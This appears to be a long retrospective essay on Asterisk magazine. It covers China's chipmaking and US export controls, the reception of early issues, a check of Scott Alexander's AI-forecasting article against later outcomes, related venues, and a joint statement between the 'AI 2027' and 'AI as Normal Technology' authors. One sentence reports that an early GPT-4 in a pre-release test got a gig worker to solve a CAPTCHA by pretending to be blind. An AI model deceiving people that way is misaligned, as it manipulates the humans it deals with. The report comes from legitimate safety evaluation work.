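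The review is good evidence that the magazine was independent of its host, but weaker evidence that it was independent of the movement as a whole. Piper says she agrees with 99% of the worldview. Her complaint is that MacAskill disagrees with most longtermists, who put preventing extinction first, and she notes that most of the movement's money for causes beyond the present day already goes to biosecurity and AI. She was criticising the movement's best-known figure from the majority's position, so a funder that cared about global catastrophic risks had little reason to object. Publishing The New Republic's argument that longtermism itself is a mistake would have been stronger evidence of independence from the movement.

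### Elmgren on China's chips

Elmgren's essay, "China's Silicon Future", is about the hardware AI depends on and China's ambition to compete with the leading powers in semiconductors. Asterisk introduced it by saying that success was "far from clear". Elmgren was a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Tag Archive* lists a September 2022 interview in which he discussed US restrictions on selling Nvidia and AMD chips to China.

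Doubt was reasonable in 2022. China was the world's largest chip market in 2021, with $192.5 billion in sales, but companies based there produced only about 6.6% of what the country consumed, according to the Hoover Institution. The state had supported the industry generously for decades, so lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

Processors improve largely because manufacturers fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same space. Apple's A4 phone processor had 149 million transistors, and the much later A16 had 16 billion, according to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*. Printing the finest patterns takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To produce it, a machine fires lasers several times in a row at droplets of molten tin in a vacuum, until they become a plasma that emits this light. As of 2026, only the Dutch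 company ASML has built machines that do this well enough for mass production, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*. To make and run the technology competitively, a company that copied a machine would still need experience gained through trial and error, established relationships with suppliers, and the ability to maintain the technology, according to War on the Rocks.

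Manufacturers can make some advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *SMIC's Next Generation Process* (TechInsights, 2022) examined a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made it without EUV, using a 7-nanometre process (the label names a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are more advanced). TechInsights expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited because working at that level without EUV is difficult. China could therefore make an advanced chip before Elmgren's essay appeared, but probably not in large numbers.

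### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October, six weeks before the issue came out, the US Department of Commerce announced export controls meant to keep China from buying high-end chips with possible military uses, running supercomputers or making its own advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the controls the most expansive in decades.

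The government set performance limits for AI chips. One was a threshold of 4,800 for a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Chinese self-driving chip that performed 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second scored 1,024, well below the threshold. The rule was meant to cover chips like Nvidia's H100, one of the most powerful AI chips of the time. Rhodium Group judged that the controls could severely limit China's production of leading-edge chips and its progress in AI hardware if the United States enforced them rigorously. The controls left China free to expand production of older types of chips, which are used in cars, medical devices and household electronics.

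People worried about AI risk had their own reasons to follow the export restrictions. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, an EA Forum post, asked when, if ever, China's AI capacity would catch up with America's, and how that fitted with forecasts of AI progress. Its two major uncertainties were whether allies would join in and how effectively the Chinese government would respond. The first became clearer by early 2023, after Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with Washington on restricting chipmaking tools.

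In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough, though still behind the best in the world. Fuller (2023) argued in *Tech War or Phony War?* that American export controls had limited effect because licensing was surprisingly loose. He wrote that China had made little progress in replacing foreign equipment but could still buy much of what it needed. If he is right, the phone was poor evidence that strict controls would fail, because the United States had not really imposed them.

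Three years later China was still behind. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made there in late 2025, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lee (2026) in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* This comparison concerns phones, so it is only indirect evidence about AI chips. Lee adds that progress in immersion DUV, an advanced form of the older technology, could narrow the gap.

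Even so, SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Customers in China accounted for 90.8% of that revenue, so the record is better evidence of domestic demand than of SMIC's ability to compete abroad.

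## The AI issue of 2023 and the magazine's place among similar venues

EA Forum readers mostly liked the first issue. Collier's launch post scored 275, and two days later a commenter called ryancbriggs reported reading and enjoying the whole issue. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, loved Piper's review of MacAskill and wanted it posted on the Forum too. Opinions on the design were more divided. Several people praised the typography and the notes beside the text, but trevor1 worried that the plain website would put newcomers off and suggested adding AI-generated pictures under the headlines. Piper replied that Asterisk was probably trying to look different from Substack and news sites.

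The harshest review appeared on the Forum in October 2023 and received no comments. The reviewer gave the issue 4 out of 10 despite calling its content above average, and mainly criticized the illustrations, the enlarged quotations and the lack of a common style, which made the issue feel like a pile of forum posts. The reviewer preferred Alexander's wine essay and Balwit's short story because they were the least like Forum posts. Leibowich's article hadn't helped the reviewer forecast better, and the reviewer found Brown's interview too general and thought Ritchie's essay held nothing new for someone with a psychology degree. The reviewer also thought that a project with at least $1 million from Open Philanthropy deserved more public scrutiny than it had received.

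Collier was aiming at outsiders, and nearly all of this feedback comes from EA Forum regulars, so it is weak evidence of whether Asterisk reached its intended readers. A psychology graduate found the essay on the replication crisis boring, but that matters little if it was written for people without that background. Asterisk's circulation isn't public, but indirect evidence suggests a small readership. Print sales bring in very little, and Reletter, a newsletter directory, has listed its Substack at number 184 among free science newsletters.

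In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who works with data in the wine trade praised Alexander's essay but objected that the studies behind it mostly used industrial wines, chosen to be as alike as possible. If so, the tasters' failures are weaker evidence about expertise than they seem.

### The AI issue

The second issue, in March 2023, was about food. The third, in June 2023, was the first about AI. Alexander described its contents in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

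Piper contributed a guide to the different camps within AI safety. Asterisk also interviewed Beth Barnes, who led the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested an early version of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. In the test that made the news, the model got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a blind person.

Jeffrey Ding's piece on China took up the question Elmgren raised in the first issue. As Alexander understood it, China was one or two years behind the United States, but these figures understated the gap, because even if American innovation stopped, China would not necessarily be ahead three years later. Avital Balwit wrote about the technical side of regulating the computing power that AI needs, and Sarah Constantin asked what would happen if chips stopped getting cheaper.

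Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth or be one more useful invention that doesn't change the long-run trend. A debate suits that question better than a one-sided interview like Esvelt's would have. The issue also included a superforecaster's piece on tech jobs, an essay on what we can learn about AI from the study of animal intelligence, a history of nuclear non-proliferation, and a short story about romance with a chatbot.

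### Alexander on what AI researchers predicted

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* is the article that readers can now check most thoroughly. It compares three ways of predicting AI progress: surveying AI researchers, pooling the guesses of experienced forecasters, and building a model.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. She asked them when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. She got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Her paper on the results was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

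Alexander first concluded that the experts had got it "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than their median prediction and six came later. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

His tally is a little rough. By the dates in his own table, three milestones arrived late and five more were overdue, for a total of eight. He also credits AI with transcribing speech as well as a human when he grades the 2016 survey, but not when he grades the later one. Even so, a split of six to eight is not evidence of a strong bias.

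Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and 740 respondents, and this time the experts did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, and the experts had dated all nine too late. AI had reached some of them before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five within about three months of the survey, though the experts had predicted they would take four to ten years. The order in which the experts expected AI to master tasks was only weakly correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

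To explain why similar people did so much worse with six more years of evidence, Alexander starts from Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Perhaps people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years away, a person asked in 2016 says 2022 and a person asked in 2022 says 2028. The median prediction moved by three years between the surveys, when it would have moved by six if the experts had kept to the same number of years and not at all if they had kept to the same dates.

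The answers on human-level AI support his suspicion that many respondents were improvising. Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap between the answers means that neither date deserves much weight.

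### Crowds and brains

Alexander then turned to Metaculus, which weights forecasters by their past accuracy. Its forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. He calls the AI advantage "about half as big", but it is 70% as big, so the crowd looks somewhat better on AI than he suggests. The AI questions may also have been harder.

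He was less impressed by its long-range forecasts. On one question about general AI, the crowd's forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, drifted back up, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published results for a larger language model called PaLM. PaLM mostly confirmed what many forecasters already believed, that bigger models trained on more computing power keep improving, so a crowd that already believed this should not have needed to change its forecast so much.

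The third method came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which also funds Asterisk. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, starts from guesses about how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, several of them based on the brain. It then projects when somebody could afford that much, as computing gets cheaper, algorithms become more efficient, and companies grow willing to spend more. Cotra's median date was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

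Alexander said this model had "in some sense" done best, since its date had moved by only 12 years, but he didn't think this meant much because one person was revising her own estimate. He had hoped that an explicit model would be steadier than the mood of the moment, but it was not. He concluded that none of the methods was good, but that together they were better than knowing nothing. He estimated that AI able to do anything humans can do was 10 to 40 years away, between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

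### How those forecasts look in 2026

The researchers' median date for AI that outperforms human workers at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that it was 2047 in the 2023 survey. That survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the thirteen-year change.

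The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a $1 million prize, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The first panel's forecast was therefore at least 40 years too late and the second's at least 11. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers still gave a median estimate of about 2054 for solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind.

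This undoes much of the "just right" verdict. In 2023 Alexander could grade only the milestones that had already been reached or whose predicted dates had passed, and the 2016 panel's largest mistake was on one that was still open. He had also treated the mathematics questions as outliers when he measured how far predictions had moved. With hindsight they were the most informative entries in the table, because the experts had brought their theorem date forward by 29 years and it was still too late.

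Todd scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that the public and superforecasters, who are practised at prediction, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He chose which forecasts to score and has long argued that powerful AI could come soon, but he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

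Alexander returned to Cotra's model in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks she was right about nearly everything that looked strange at the time, above all that progress would come from huge amounts of computing power. The model went wrong on one input, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed about 30%, but a later review by John Crox, using data from the research group Epoch, found about 200%.

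In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it, effective computing power (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 3.6-fold a year. The actual rate was 10.7-fold. Because the difference compounds, the gap of around a trillionfold that AI had to cross takes about 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second. With the corrected figures, Davidson's version gives 2030 instead of 2043.

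Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress than that. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had decided her answer in advance, and that if she had used a better figure here, she would have changed another to keep the date respectable. The reply was that she had used the only study available, which isn't quite true, since she mentions an earlier one and sets it aside. The reply also included a correct point, that even the unadjusted figure would have been far too slow. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 68% a year, a third of the real one. Social pressure may have played some part, but it isn't needed to explain the mistake.

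An explicit model can be badly wrong and still be useful, because other people can find the faulty part and replace it, which they can't do with a survey median. The same was true of Leibowich's monkeypox forecast.

Alexander's advice to readers has aged less well. He told them not to shift the forecasts earlier or later to correct for a supposed bias, because their guess would be worse than the experts'. But he had just shown that the 2022 panel was too slow on all nine milestones, and that all three methods had moved towards earlier dates. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision have reason to make it now. A reader who had moved every date earlier would have done better on nearly every forecast that has come due since. It is too soon to judge the range of 2033 to 2063 itself. In 2026 Alexander described the live debate as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s,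 so part of it now lies before his range begins.

### Other places to argue about AI

Asterisk shares writers and readers with several other venues, and the main difference between them is who decides what appears.

| Venue | Who selects and edits | Usual readers | Form of the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Its editors | Curious outsiders in intention, many insiders in practice | Edited essays, interviews and debates |
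| LessWrong | Members post, votes and moderators decide what is prominent | Rationalists and AI safety researchers | Technical posts with long comment threads |
| EA Forum | Members post, votes and moderators decide what is prominent | Effective altruists | Posts on priorities, funding and careers |
| Astral Codex Ten | Alexander alone | His own large following | One writer's essays, with replies to critics |
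| Future Perfect | Journalists and editors at Vox | General news readers | News articles and explainers |
| Works in Progress | Its editors | People interested in technology and growth | Long essays, with AI as one subject among many |

On the two forums, anyone can object to a claim within minutes, and the author often answers. This helps catch mistakes, but newcomers have to learn the vocabulary and work out which commenters to trust. Asterisk does more of that work before publication. This makes the argument easier to follow, but the best objections may appear elsewhere, as happened with the wine essay.

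The venues are less separate than they look in the table, because they share writers. Piper was writing for Future Perfect when Asterisk launched, and Alexander wrote on LessWrong as Yvain before he had his own blog, according to EA Forum's *Scott Alexander*. An early commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that Asterisk's writers seemed to be a group of friends and asked whether strangers could submit. The question was fair, because a new magazine adds fewer new views if the same people write everywhere, even if an editor can make their familiar arguments clearer.

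Works in Progress is the magazine most similar to Asterisk. It belongs to progress studies, a movement that wants to speed up scientific and economic progress, and when Asterisk launched, one EA Forum reader called it "like Works in Progress but for EA". Alexander joked that the two movements must "look exactly the same to everyone on the outside". He then explained that people in progress studies think mostly about the benefits of faster technology, while effective altruists think mostly about the risks, though they might still want to speed up technologies that reduce those risks. He added that effective altruists care more about animal suffering and less about why the Industrial Revolution happened. He called this an unfair oversimplification, and Asterisk's first issue supports that caveat, since Vollrath's essay on why some countries grew rich would have fitted well in Works in Progress.

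### AI coverage since 2025

In 2025 Asterisk began training people who write about AI as well as publishing them. Its AI Blogging Fellowship offered a $1,000 stipend and six weeks of editing to 15 people who knew an AI subject well. Each would write three posts in that time. The mentors included Alexander, Dean Ball of the White House science office and Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic. More than 900 people applied, according to Reletter.

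The editors started the programme because they thought that conversations at AI offices were often better than anything online, and that much public writing about AI was shallow or insular. They borrowed the structure from a programme run by Roots of Progress, a progress studies organisation. Works in Progress and the publisher Asimov Press have a similar scheme, funded by the payments company Stripe. Asimov Press' *A Writing Fellowship on Scientific Progress* describes four to six writers who each produce an article a month for six months. Asterisk's programme is shorter and aims to start blogs, so it focuses more on developing writers than on producing articles.

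Austin Chen, who gave $10,000 through Manifund, called Asterisk one of the biggest public communication successes in and around effective altruism. AI is still only part of what Asterisk covers, and Chen also wished somebody would start a magazine of the same quality about AI safety.

Asterisk's most ambitious piece on AI, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in November 2025 and brought together two groups who disagree about nearly everything after 2030. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future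 and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini drafted the piece as a joint statement, and Collier edited it.

The statement has eleven points. Both sides say that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, that outsiders should audit the leading developers, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agree that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The "AI 2027" side thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive in that time, with median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it will take a long period of real-world feedback, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

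Some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after the statement, AI was solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Few readers of the statement would have expected this by 2026, though one could argue that mathematics isn't science or that people still chose the problems.

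The "AI 2027" scenario has erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Even at that pace, progress is hardly gradual. The finding doesn't settle the dispute, because both camps expected AI to do well on tests over these years and disagree about how soon that will change the rest of the economy. The joint statement ends with a plan to develop measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.
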